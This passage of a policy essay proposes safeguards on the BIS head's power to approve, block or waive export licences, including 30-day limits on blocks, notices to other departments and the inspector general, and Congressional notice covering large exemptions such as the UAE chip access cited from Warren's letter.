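A better rule would allow overrides but make them hard to hide and hard to carry out alone. The head of BIS could approve a sale over another department's objection only with written agreement from that department's head or a decision by the president. The BIS head could immediately block a sale that every department supported, but the block would end after 30 days unless another department agreed to extend it. The time limit matters because an official who could block sales permanently could use that power for extortion.

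The computer system should also notify a department whenever someone changes a condition that department proposed, and send the inspector general every override with the reasons for it. These messages would be little trouble to send, but the 30-day limit could cause bigger problems if BIS had secret information about a buyer and struggled to persuade another department in time. No experiment has tested such limits, but the Illinois licence scandal and Malaysia's 1MDB case show how easily a superior can close an inquiry when no outsider has to agree.

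An agency head can also avoid the procedure by changing who needs a licence. Warren's letter says that BIS changed the UAE's status in its rules, which gave G42 access to advanced chips without a licence. A lottery or second inspector offers no protection when no licence is required. If Congress adopted a notice rule for chips like the one for arms sales, it should also cover large exemptions, with the other departments' written opinions attached to each notice.
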